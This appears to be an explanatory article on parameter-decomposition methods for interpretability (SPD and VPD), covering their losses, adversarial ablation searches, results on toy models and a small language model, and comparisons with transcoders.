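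In practice, training adjusts the weights of the importance networks, which then produce new importances. The same gradients also adjust the subcomponents' vectors. If the subcomponent for column 3 also contained a little of column 1, a mask of 0.44 would remove part of that contribution and change the output for feature 1. The resulting gradient would help move the misplaced part of column 1 into the subcomponent for column 1.

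### Why no top-k rule is needed

SPD lets the number of important subcomponents vary with the input, so researchers don't have to choose k in advance. It also avoids the jumps in the loss that APD's selection caused, since a small change in g only slightly changes the range of possible masks. Even a subcomponent with g = 0 has an average mask of 0.5, so it takes part in nearly every forward pass and can still receive a gradient that corrects it.

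SPD users must still choose β₃, the strength of the importance penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues found that it needs much less careful tuning than k. They argue that any positive value would work in an ideal case with no noise, perfect numerical precision and no interference from idle mechanisms. Real networks have interference, and Goodfire acknowledges that SPD remains noticeably sensitive to its settings.

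SPD can't lower the penalty by splitting one needed subcomponent into two, because the penalty applies to importance and not to size. If two subcomponents each contain half of column 1, the network needs both whenever feature 1 is on. Each has an importance of about 1, so the penalty doubles. Splitting does lower the penalty in a sparse autoencoder that penalises the pth power of each activation, if p is greater than 1. With p = 2, an activation of 1 gives a penalty of 1, but two activations of 0.5 give only 0.25 each, or 0.5 in total.

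For the same reason, the penalty doesn't directly shrink the subcomponents. SPD's subcomponents already have rank one, so it also doesn't need APD's simplicity loss, which caused shrinkage. The importances do shrink a little, but a predicted importance of 0.95 still allows a mask of 1.

### Results on the superposition models

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated APD's tests on the two superposition models and also tested the versions with an identity matrix between W and Wᵀ, on which APD had failed. The table gives the average cosine and length ratio between the columns of W and their best matches.

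| Target model | APD cosine | SPD cosine | APD length ratio | SPD length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, identity added | – | 1.000 | – | 0.992 |
| 40 features, identity added | – | 1.000 | – | 1.031 |

The shrinkage is almost gone, and the results held across random seeds. A high cosine similarity is also stronger evidence here than it was for APD, because all the columns of a rank-one matrix lie along one line. The pentagon's five columns lie along five different lines, so matching them all takes at least five subcomponents. SPD started with 20 subcomponents in the five-feature model, and all but five shrank to almost nothing.

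The identity matrix is a test for feature splitting. In the five-feature model, it receives five different directions, and a sparse dictionary could assign an entry to each. SPD found two subcomponents of noticeable size, which sum to the identity matrix, and in the larger model it found ten. In each model, the number equals the rank of the matrix, which is the fewest rank-one pieces that can add up to it. The individual pieces have no particular meaning, since many other sets of pieces would sum to the same matrix.

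Random masks help explain this result because they add error to a decomposition that uses one subcomponent per direction and cancels the excess with leftovers. The leftovers and the four idle subcomponents would get random masks, so their contributions would no longer cancel. If the leftovers consisted of two rank-one pieces, the average squared error in the hidden vector would be about 31% of its squared length. The two-piece split avoids this error because both pieces are kept in full. The result is good evidence that SPD resists one kind of splitting, though only for a linear map that every input uses in full.

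### Compressed computation in one, two and three layers

SPD also did better than APD on the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Each subcomponent of the MLP's input matrix matched one function and used the same neurons as the target model, with nearly the same weights. When Bushnaq and colleagues set a single input to 0.75, only the matching subcomponent was important. APD's components had often implemented part of a second function, but SPD's did not. Unlike APD, SPD treated the output matrix as one large component.

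The number of subcomponents in this experiment is limited evidence, because SPD started with exactly 100 for each matrix and could not have found more. The deeper models are a better test. For the version with 50 neurons spread over two layers, SPD started with 400 subcomponents per matrix and reduced them to 100 for each input matrix, again one per function. The neurons' contributions were systematically a little too large, and the researchers did not know why.

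They also built a three-layer version that computes 102 functions with 51 neurons, which APD could not decompose. SPD started with 500 subcomponents per matrix and found 102 in each input matrix. It needed larger importance networks, with 128 hidden neurons instead of 16. In both deeper models the results depended on the random seed, possibly because of unlucky starting values. SPD is clearly more stable than APD, but a user who didn't know the right answer might have trouble telling a good run from a bad one.

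In that situation, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest checking that the unmasked subcomponents perform as well as the target model and that at least some importances reach 1 on most inputs. If none reach 1, the penalty is probably too strong. One could also insert an identity matrix into a language model and see whether SPD recovers it as a single high-rank component.

### Extending SPD to transformers

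SPD's importance networks take one number at a time as input, which is a problem for text. Christensen and Smith give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". When the model reaches "manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first. But if both have the same activations at some matrix, separate importance networks must assign them the same importance.

In November 2025, Christensen and Smith addressed this by placing a small attention layer before the importance networks. It combines information from across the text and records each token's position, so the same word can have different importances in different places. On texts of 1,024 tokens, the layer slowed training from nine steps a second to six. They also added a reconstruction loss computed with every mask equal to its importance, because the random masks alone gave a noisy signal.

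They tested the method on induction, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Each sequence contained a special token twice, once at a random position and once at the end. The model had to predict the token that had followed the special token the first time. It had two layers, each with one attention head and no MLP. Solving the task requires the first layer to mark the token after the special one, and the second layer to find the marked token and copy its identity to the end.

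An attention head's query and key matrices determine which tokens attend to which, and its value matrix determines what information moves between them. SPD started with 100 subcomponents per matrix but used only one in each query and key matrix, one in the first layer's value matrix and 11 in the second layer's. Most were important only at the positions where the two-step solution requires them. Christensen and Smith think the second layer's value matrix requires more subcomponents because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens, and each rank-one subcomponent can write in only one direction.

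The decomposed model almost exactly matched the original model's output, but this did not guarantee a match inside the network. The attention patterns matched closely in the second layer (KL divergence 0.002) but not in the first (0.385). Some of the first-layer difference may come from attention that doesn't affect the answer, since training compared only the final prediction.

The other target was GPT-2-small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Christensen and Smith decomposed it on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, SPD could build a new, smaller circuit out of weights that the model uses for neither sentence, instead of recovering the model's own circuit. It often put the answer directly into the last layer. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith replaced only a random subset of the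 layers at a time, so that a new circuit could not depend on all its parts being present. For this model they used an importance function without the attention layer.

The two sentences needed 96 subcomponents in total. In the first MLP, two were important only for the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one was important only for "Woods". Removing their directions from the original model made the correct sport much less likely, with little effect on a set of 100 other facts. For basketball, removing the directions for both the first name and the surname worked best. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected only the link from athlete to sport.

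Christensen and Smith conclude that some facts originate in the first MLP, although earlier work had pointed to the middle layers. In the basketball example, the model still made the prediction after they removed the entire layer where editing the fact works best. Editing a fact in a layer therefore doesn't show that the network stores it there. Their evidence for the first layer is more limited. Removing that whole MLP breaks the model, so the test can't show whether a particular fact originates there. Two sentences also aren't enough to distinguish a subcomponent for basketball from one for Kobe Bryant, because the sport and the name always appear together.

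### Grouping subcomponents into components

SPD's main unfinished step is to combine subcomponents into full parameter components. A function spread over three layers appears as at least three subcomponents, and an identity matrix is split into as many subcomponents as its rank. Bushnaq and colleagues knew which subcomponents belonged together in the toy models, but nobody knows this for a language model.

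The obvious approach is to group subcomponents that tend to be important on the same inputs. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2026) does this by correlating their importances. The method recovered the known mechanisms in synthetic models, and in small language models it found groups that seemed to track important entities or verb tense. The groups in language models are hypotheses that still need causal tests. Correlation is also undefined when a subcomponent's importance never changes, which is a problem for subcomponents like those of the identity matrix.

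In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner grouped the subcomponents from 15 SPD runs on the one-, two- and three-layer models. The groups' agreement with the known mechanisms was at least 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. These scores depend on knowing the right number of groups in advance. On 27 other decompositions with a known grouping, the same approach did no better than chance because the learned importances contained no useful signal. Grouping by importance can work only if SPD has predicted the importances well.

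Bushnaq and colleagues later developed a method for grouping subcomponents based on the minimum description length principle. They rarely used it in their work on a language model, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents one at a time. As a result, the original goal of finding whole mechanisms remains largely untested outside toy models.

SPD's design may also affect which subcomponents it finds. An importance network receives only the activations entering its own matrix, so it may mark a subcomponent as important even if a later layer discards its output. Like APD's simplicity loss, SPD's penalty favours mechanisms within a single layer. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest giving the importance networks information from the whole model and finding a penalty that depends less on layer boundaries.

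## Mechanistic faithfulness and adversarial ablation

With random masks alone, SPD found the right parts of most toy models. On language models, Bushnaq and colleagues found faults that the smaller tests had not revealed. They concluded that they had underestimated the importance of the worst combinations of ablations, which random masks seldom produce. Their 2026 method, VPD, keeps SPD's subcomponents, importances and masks, but also searches for the most harmful masks during training. It aims for mechanistic faithfulness, which means that the output stays the same however one ablates the subcomponents that an input doesn't need.

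### Matching the output once

Suppose a decomposition marks some subcomponents as needed on an input and the rest as idle. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the output to stay roughly the same as the target model's no matter which idle subcomponents are ablated, fully or partially. Removing all the idle subcomponents together tests only one combination. Ten idle subcomponents can be kept or removed in 1,024 ways, and partial ablations allow infinitely many more.

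The obvious check is also easy to pass. Bushnaq and colleagues report that adding it to the training loss makes the match almost perfect. They left it out because a better score wouldn't mean that the decomposition had captured more of the model's computation.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, raises the same concern about transcoders. A transcoder can match a layer's output while computing it differently, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list through different steps.

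### Two components that cancel

Bushnaq and colleagues describe two components that can be removed together but not separately, for example because they push the output in opposite directions. A network with a single weight of 1 computes y = x, and that weight can be split into three components, 1, 3 and −3. Removing the last two together leaves y = x. Removing only the 3 gives y = −2x, and removing only the −3 gives y = 4x.

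Under the obvious check, the 3 and the −3 count as idle, since removing both leaves the output unchanged. Under the stricter condition both are needed, because ablating either one alone changes the output. If the pair is an artifact of the decomposition, the two extra components now add to the importance penalty on every input, so training favours removing them. If the target model does produce two large contributions that cancel, its output depends on their balance, and an explanation should include both.

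### One component for every input

The other case is a decomposition that works as a lookup table. Each training input has its own simple component, which produces the right output on that input and is marked as needed only there. A final component, marked as never needed, contains the difference between the target model's weights and the sum of the other components. This decomposition reproduces every training output using one component per input. It reveals nothing about how the model computes those outputs, because one can build the components that produce them without looking at the weights.

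The hand-set pentagon shows how this can happen. The first column of W is (1.203, 0), and the output for feature 1 depends only on that column's length. Suppose the training data has two inputs, feature 1 at full strength and at half strength. Suppose also that the first input's component has first column (0, 1.203), the second's has first column (−1.203, 0), and all their other entries are zero. Neither column points in the right direction, but each component gives the correct output for its input (1 and 0.277).

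Ablating the leftover while keeping both components changes the first column to (−1.203, 1.203), which has twice the squared length, and raises the outputs to 2.447 and 1.000. The decomposition can satisfy the stricter condition only by marking all three components as needed on both inputs. A lookup table with a million entries would then need all of them on every input, so it would no longer be a short description.

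Olah produced this failure in a trained transcoder. The target network returned the absolute value of each number in a list, and a transcoder trained to imitate it learned the expected features. Olah then repeated one list, three 1s followed by zeros, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that fired on that list and produced its output, although the network treated the list like any other. Such features appeared only when the data repeated an input and training rewarded sparsity. Olah describes these experiments as preliminary.

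Ruling out lookup tables also lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose the model needs one set of components on one input and another set on a second input. If the decomposition is mechanistically faithful, a network containing both sets should still give the right output on both inputs, because every component is either needed or harmless on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations of single predictions into explanations of narrow tasks, and eventually of the whole model.

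### Searching for harmful masks

SPD sets each mask to g + (1 − g)r, where g is the importance and r is a random number from 0 to 1. VPD does this too, but it also makes a second set of masks by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes each r in the direction that increases the output error. VPD clips r to the range 0 to 1 after each step. The search can only increase the error through subcomponents whose importance is below 1, since the others keep a mask of 1.

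Gradient ascent can find the worst-case masks for the cancelling pair in two steps. Suppose a decomposition wrongly gives both components an importance of 0. On an input of 1, the squared error is 9(m₁ − m₂)², where m₁ and m₂ are the components' masks. Random masks give an average error of 1.5. If the masks start at 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.36. One step of gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves them to 0.96 and 0.04, which raises the error to 7.6. The next step moves them to 1 and 0, which gives the maximum error of 9.

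Random masks have another weakness in a large model. With thousands of idle subcomponents, the masks average about a half, so training almost never removes nearly all of them at once. This may be why a second decomposition that Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial search did worse than the one trained with it, especially when r was small and the idle subcomponents were therefore almost absent.

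A fresh search at every training step would be slow, so VPD keeps one set of r values throughout training, with a separate value for each subcomponent at each token position in a batch, and updates them three times per training step. The text changes with every batch, so the search has little chance to adapt to any one passage. However, training could trap the search where it no longer finds harmful masks. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore start a new search with more steps on each batch when they evaluate the finished decomposition.

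### The leftover term

SPD's subcomponents sum only approximately to the target model's weights. VPD makes the sum exact by adding a leftover term to each matrix:

Δ = W − (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ)

To keep this from reopening the loophole that the lookup table exploits, VPD fixes the leftover's importance at 0 and masks it like any other idle part, including with the harmful masks. Anything important in the leftover would then cause errors. Because the leftover can have a high rank and so contain complicated mechanisms, a separate loss also keeps its entries small.

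### A penalty on frequent use

A single rank-one subcomponent can still implement several unrelated computations. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a theoretical design that packs 64 rank-one circuits into layers of width 21. Only one circuit is active at a time, and the circuits come in groups of eight that share either the neurons they read from or the neurons they write to. If eight circuits write in the same direction u, their sum is u(v₁ + v₂ + … + v₈)ᵀ, which still has rank one. Each input needs exactly one subcomponent whether the decomposition has 64 separate subcomponents or eight merged ones, so the importance penalty is the same.

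VPD adds a penalty that depends on how often each subcomponent is needed. Let s be the sum of gᵖ for one subcomponent over all the token positions in a batch, where p is the exponent from SPD's importance penalty. If importances are all 0 or 1, s is simply the number of positions that need the subcomponent. Its frequency penalty, before dividing by the number of positions, is

s log₂(1 + s)

In a batch of 6,400 positions that uses the 64 circuits equally often, each separate subcomponent has s = 100, so the average penalty per position is log₂ 101, or about 6.7. Each merged subcomponent has s = 800, so the average is log₂ 801, or about 9.6. The penalty therefore favours separate subcomponents.

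Bushnaq and colleagues offer a justification based on description length. A rounding error in a subcomponent does harm each time that subcomponent is needed, so one that is needed often must be stored more precisely. The number of extra bits grows roughly with the logarithm of how often it is needed. They admit that they chose the formula mainly by trial and error and don't know whether it is the best one.

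The penalty would also favour splitting a subcomponent that really performs a single computation on every input. Two halves, each needed half the time, would lower the penalty by about one per position. The ablation requirement protects against this, because each half must be removable on the other half's inputs without changing the output.

### The full objective

VPD minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

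L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_stochastic + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_leftover

| Loss | What it penalises | Condition it serves | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | KL divergence under the harmful masks | Mechanistic faithfulness | 0.5 |
| Stochastic | KL divergence under random masks | Mechanistic faithfulness | 0.5 |
| Importance | Sum of gᵖ | Minimality | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Frequent use of a subcomponent | Simplicity | 0.0001 |
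| Leftover | Mean squared entry of Δ | Parameter faithfulness | 10,000,000 |

The stochastic loss mainly keeps training from stalling early, and it also keeps training from favoring the worst cases over ordinary ones. The large loss weight on the leftover is less extreme than it looks because the leftover's squared entries are tiny, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that the weight's exact value mattered little. The importance weight and the two learning rates, for training and for the search, need the most tuning.

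VPD also makes several smaller changes. It masks a random selection of matrices, rather than all of them or one at a time. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the importance penalty at first but about 0.4 by the end. This gives training time to sort out the subcomponents before the pressure to eliminate small importances becomes strong. Finally, VPD prevents masks from falling slightly below zero, as they could in SPD. Bushnaq and colleagues traced some of SPD's instability, including spurious splitting, to these negative masks.

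A single transformer now predicts all the importances. It receives the activations entering every decomposed matrix, at every position in the text, so it can take later layers into account. It has about 540 million weights, judging by its published dimensions, which is eight times as many as the target model has. Each importance network in SPD had a few dozen.

### Decomposing a language model

The target model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which Bushnaq and colleagues trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, and left out the matrices that convert tokens to and from activations. Decomposition took 400,000 training steps and about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the target model was trained on.

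The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents. At the end, 9,972 were still alive, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) have an importance above zero at a given token position.

| Layer | Subcomponents at the start | Alive at the end | Used per token position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
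| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

This is about 8.5 subcomponents per matrix at each position, while the matrices have ranks of up to 768. If all 24 matrices have full rank, as trained matrices usually do, rebuilding them would take 18,432 rank-one pieces, and only 9,972 subcomponents are live. The rest of the weights must lie in the dead subcomponents and the leftover, which the decomposition treats as having almost no effect on the output.

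To see how well the parts reproduce the model, Bushnaq and colleagues measured the loss on new text under different masks, with the leftover excluded. They also found the point in the target model's training at which it had the same loss, and they express this point as the share of pretraining compute recovered.

| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | 100% |
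| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only importances above 0 kept | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only importances above 0.1 kept | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Masks equal to importances | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only importances above 0.5 kept | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With all subcomponents kept, the model predicts text about as well as it did 82% of the way through training, but with only the needed ones, it does about as well as it did 12% of the way through. The percentage of training matched falls quickly as loss rises because most of the improvement in a language model's loss comes early in training, and the rest takes a lot of computation. A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability (geometric mean) of 6.7% for the correct next token, and a loss of 2.94 to 5.3%.

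Bushnaq and colleagues found only one comparable figure, 10% for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million dictionary entries at one layer of GPT-4. VPD gets 8 to 27% with masks on all four layers of its model, but the comparison is loose because the two models differ so much in size and training.

In the table, random masks keep about half of each idle subcomponent and give a loss of 2.84, while removing these subcomponents altogether gives 2.94. If they were truly idle, removing them would make no difference. Each may do very little, but together they still help the model's predictions.

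### The decomposition under attack

For the adversarial test, Bushnaq and colleagues used a batch of 128 texts, each 512 tokens long. They searched for one value of r for each subcomponent and used it across the whole batch.

| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the target model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A KL divergence of 0.83 means that the masked model gives the tokens the target model expects about 2.3 times less probability than the target model does, on a geometric average. That is considerable damage, but the text it generates is not complete nonsense. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of about 8. At 25, the masked model is much worse than random guessing because it is confident in the wrong tokens. Setting all 24 matrices to zero gives a divergence of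 67.

A long enough search finds combinations of supposedly idle subcomponents whose ablation wrecks the model. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* concludes that subcomponents are real computational structure if they sum to the network, are simple, are rarely needed and still behave like the original. The last condition holds for random masks and short searches, but not for long searches.

### How much robustness is enough?

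Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition shouldn't have to survive every possible attack. They give the example of a network with many circuits in superposition, where idle circuits still add a little noise to the output. The total noise normally stays small because the positive and negative contributions largely cancel. Suppose 10,000 idle circuits each add either 0.001 or −0.001. With random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1. An attack that removes all the negative contributions and keeps the positive ones raises it to about 5. To survive this attack, a decomposition would have to mark many idle circuits as needed, and the description would no longer be short.

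Theory supports the premise that the noise is small on ordinary inputs. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) studies gates that read features stored in superposition. When k features are active in d dimensions, a gate receives interference of order √(k/d), or about 0.1 for 10 features in 1,000 dimensions. The paper's results on how many dimensions a network needs for reliable answers assume random features and inputs, so they don't cover an adversary who picks errors that add up.

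Olah reaches a similar conclusion about transcoders. The invented feature disappeared when the transcoder was trained to respond to small input changes in the same way as the original network. But Olah advises against requiring an exact match, because superposition produces many tiny responses that aren't worth modelling.

The argument is convincing for attacks tuned to a single input, but it doesn't excuse the results in the table. Bushnaq and colleagues made the search use the same r values for the whole batch so that it would have to rely on systematic flaws instead of noise. By that standard, a divergence of 25 suggests systematic flaws. The search may still have exploited some noise, since it adjusted about 39,000 numbers to fit only 65,536 token positions. Applying the same masks to new text would help settle this, because damage due to noise should mostly disappear, while damage due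 to a flaw in the decomposition should remain. Bushnaq and colleagues don't blame noise for the whole result either, and they expect much greater robustness is possible.

As a practical standard, they propose that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people are likely to perform. If someone removes the subcomponents needed for biology, for example, the model should behave as before on other subjects. The chosen masks are unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated input, and if they do, the model does worse only on that input. This is a sensible standard, but the number of search steps doesn't show whether a decomposition meets it, because nobody knows whether an ordinary edit is closer to a random mask or to one found after 160 steps.

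A more direct test would be to combine explanations. One could take the subcomponents needed on one input, add those needed on several others, and check whether the output on the first input changes. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest focusing the adversarial search on these combinations, which are the ones that matter for building a larger explanation.

### From subcomponents to components

The search is also stricter than the definition of mechanistic faithfulness requires, because it ablates subcomponents one by one instead of whole components. Suppose one subcomponent of a mechanism writes something in one layer, and another erases it in the next layer on inputs where nothing uses it. Removing the whole mechanism on those inputs would have no effect, but removing only the subcomponent that erases would change the output, so VPD would count both as needed. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know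 how often this matters, and suggest that future methods group subcomponents during training.

VPD groups them afterwards. It first rounds each importance to 0 or 1, with a cutoff at 0.01, and counts a group as needed wherever any of its members is. For k groups, the description length to minimise is

Σᵢ sᵢ(log₂ k + αrᵢ)

where sᵢ is the number of positions that need group i and rᵢ is the group's total rank. This is the formula that Braun and colleagues used to motivate minimality and simplicity, summed over a whole dataset.

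The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups, usually one of the few pairs whose merger shortens the description most. Some randomness in the choice helps it avoid getting stuck with a poor early merger. It continues until one group is left, then returns to the grouping it had when further mergers stopped shortening the description.

α determines how readily groups merge, as in the original formula. With 10,000 groups and α = 8, merging two equally common rank-one subcomponents shortens the description if at least 55% of each one's uses coincide with the other's.

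The method compares importances only at the same token position, so it can miss mechanisms that span several positions. For example, the query and key subcomponents of an induction mechanism may never be needed at the same token. Bushnaq and colleagues also didn't tune α carefully, so the groups they found may not be the best available.

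## Whether components match recognisable functions

VPD's training objective favours subcomponents that add up to the target model's weights and are rarely needed, but it has no term for whether people can understand them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore had to check separately whether the subcomponents of their small language model perform recognisable functions.

A subcomponent convincingly matches a function only if the inputs on which it matters have something in common and removing it changes the output in a way that fits the function. For instance, a subcomponent for French should matter on French text, and removing it should make the model worse at French. A list of example inputs can show what they have in common, but not what removing the subcomponent does.

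### Labels and what they leave out

Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, label the 10,000 subcomponents that were most often important, about as many as were still alive after training. For each subcomponent, Gemini received up to 30 passages in which the subcomponent's importance exceeded 0.1 at some token, with 20 tokens of context on either side. It also received lists of the tokens most associated with the subcomponent in the text and in the decomposed model's predictions. It returned a label of about eight words and a short explanation.

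Many labels are easy to understand. Among the value subcomponents in layer 1 (the second of four, counting from 0), one is important on conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another on words that give a position in time, such as "December" and "2002". The importances behind the labels come from training with ablations, so the passages show where the model depends on each subcomponent, but not what it contributes there. The list of predicted tokens gives only a hint of that contribution, because a prediction depends on the whole model.

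Cao and colleagues make this objection in general terms. A subcomponent reads one direction and writes another, so what it writes may not mean the same as the inputs on which it is important. To test this, they propose training a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and finding the feature each subcomponent affects most. A language model then judges whether the feature and the subcomponent respond to similar text, and they subtract the score for random pairings from the resulting score.

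Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim checked each description of a single weight by ablation, which would be a stricter test of VPD's labels. VPD's labelling procedure has no such step, so its labels are best treated as hypotheses.

### Intruder detection

Intruder detection tests whether a subcomponent's examples have anything in common, without relying on a label. A language model receives four passages on which the subcomponent is important and one on which it isn't, and has to pick out the odd one. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues chose intruders with a density of activations similar to that of the other passages, presumably so that the model could not identify them just by counting highlighted tokens.

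They compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP, while each feature of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers. These are strong baselines. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reported that, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoder features were at least as interpretable as those of sparse autoencoders.

Ignoring importances below 0.1 drastically improved VPD's score. With that cutoff, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as the features of transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's activations. They scored better than the features of transcoders that, like VPD, were trained end to end (on the model's final output).

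Bushnaq and colleagues defend the cutoff by noting that removing subcomponents with importances below 0.1 barely affects the model's loss. This is a fair reason to treat the small importances as noise. But the average of 205 subcomponents per token position counts every importance above zero, so it describes a slightly different decomposition from the one tested.

The test can also give misleading results. If a subcomponent has two unrelated functions and each accounts for half of its uses, all four examples come from the same function only one time in eight, so the judge usually sees a confusing mixture and the score falls. If one function accounts for 95% of the uses, all four examples come from it 81% of the time, and the judge can easily miss the other. A subcomponent that is important on nearly every token would probably fail because its examples have nothing in common, but it may still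 have a clear function.

Cao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on larger models, decomposing one matrix in each, and VPD did much worse. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, VPD scored 0.20, no better than guessing. Their own method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), scored 0.62. ASPD uses one set of sparse features to rebuild the model's activations and to switch the weight components on and off. VPD's components were also more redundant. The average overlap between the sets of tokens on which two components fired was 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

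This result is a serious warning about scaling, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers were testing a competitor to their own method, and they trained every decomposition on 2 billion tokens, while Goodfire used about 13 billion. They also count a component as firing whenever its importance is above zero. If they scored VPD that way, they left out the cutoff that had helped so much in Goodfire's test. Adding their training signal, which compares the matrix's own output with the original, made VPD's components more interpretable and more varied, though still less so than ASPD's. VPD's usual signal, which comes from the model's final output, may be too weak for a matrix deep inside a large network.

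### Accuracy for a given number of parts

Readable parts have limited use if they account for little of what the model does. So Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once, either with transcoders or with only the important VPD subcomponents, and measured how much the loss rose.

It isn't obvious how to count parts fairly, because a cross-layer feature writes to several layers and VPD uses two matrices for each MLP. The comparison used three counts: active parts per module, active parts per MLP output, and the total number of weights in the active parts. On all three, VPD raised the loss less than cross-layer features did for a given count.

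However, the transcoders in this comparison were trained to match activations, while VPD was trained to match the model's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained new transcoders to match the model's output, VPD's lead disappeared.

The results depended on what each transcoder received as input. In the clean-input setting, it received the original model's activations. In the error-propagating setting, it received activations that included errors from earlier transcoders. A third setting replaced only one MLP at a time. The table shows the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD.

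| Method | Setting it was trained for | A different setting |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, clean input | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with errors propagating |
| Transcoders, errors propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with clean input |
| Transcoders, one MLP at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four replaced |
| VPD | – | 0.32–0.42 in all three settings |

A rise of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct next token about a third less probability, on a geometric average. A rise of 3 reduces that probability to a twentieth of its original value. The best transcoders therefore beat VPD in the setting they were trained for, but most became nearly useless in another.

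An exact copy of each MLP would do equally well in every setting. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned both to imitate the MLPs and to compensate for one another's errors. They see VPD's slightly worse but steadier results as a consequence of staying faithful to the model.

That explanation is plausible, but VPD also had an advantage in training. It was trained with random subsets of the matrices masked, which covers conditions much like all three settings, and on about 26 times as much text as the transcoders, which got 500 million tokens. Oddly, masking all 24 matrices raised the loss by only 0.23 in the earlier results, less than masking the MLPs alone does here, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The comparison shows that VPD's subcomponents can compete with transcoder features, but not that they are better parts.

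### Splitting an attention score into pairs

VPD also applies to attention, whereas a transcoder imitates only an MLP. For each token, an attention head scores that token and every earlier one, and softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. Each score is the dot product of a query, which the query matrix computes from the current token, and a key, which the key matrix computes from the token being scored.

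VPD writes both matrices as sums of rank-one subcomponents, so the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ_c Σ_d (v_c·x)(u_c·R u_d)(v_d·y)

Here x and y are the activations at the current token and the other token. The query subcomponent c reads along v_c and writes along u_c, and the key subcomponent d does the same with v_d and u_d. The matrix R rotates the key by an amount that depends on the distance between the tokens, which is how this model encodes position.

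Suppose the two read directions give dot products of 2 and 3, and the write directions have a dot product of 0.5 after rotation. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to a token's attention score. If that score would otherwise be 0, and the only other token also has a score of 0, the pair raises the token's share of the attention from 50% to 95%.

A subcomponent can act in several heads at once. The six heads in a layer read from the same residual stream, but each has its own section of the query and key matrices. A query subcomponent therefore has one read direction and a write direction divided into six sections, one for each head. In the example, if the write directions had a dot product of only 0.1 in another head, the same pair would add 0.6 to the score there, resulting in 65% of the attention.

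The rotation makes some pairs sensitive to distance. If there were only one rotation, of 30 degrees per token, two write directions that align at a distance of one token would be at right angles at four tokens and opposed at seven. The real model combines many rotations at different speeds, so the pattern can be more complicated.

Layer 1 has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, which gives 720 pairs. The formula is exact only when the dead subcomponents and leftover terms are included. It would hold for any way of splitting the two matrices into rank-one pieces, including singular value decomposition, so it isn't evidence for VPD by itself. The question is whether a few of VPD's pairs account for attention patterns that people recognise.

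### Attention to recent tokens

Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. In this model, head 1 of layer 1 gives the previous token about 60% of its attention, but several other heads in the layer also attend to it. Researchers usually study this behaviour one head at a time.

Bushnaq and colleagues traced a preference for nearby tokens to one pair of subcomponents. Query subcomponent 316 is important on 96.7% of tokens, and key subcomponent 329 on 99.8%. They also have the largest weights of any query and key subcomponents in the layer. Judging by the weights, the pair raises the attention score most at short distances and has little effect, or even lowers the score, further back. This pattern holds in nearly every head and is strongest in head 1.

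To test the pair, they ablated the query subcomponents one at a time and measured the average attention at each distance. Without query 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. On individual prompts, they also removed only the pair's contribution to the attention scores, which again destroyed attention to recent tokens. This second test is more specific, because ablating query 316 also removes the pairs it forms with other keys.

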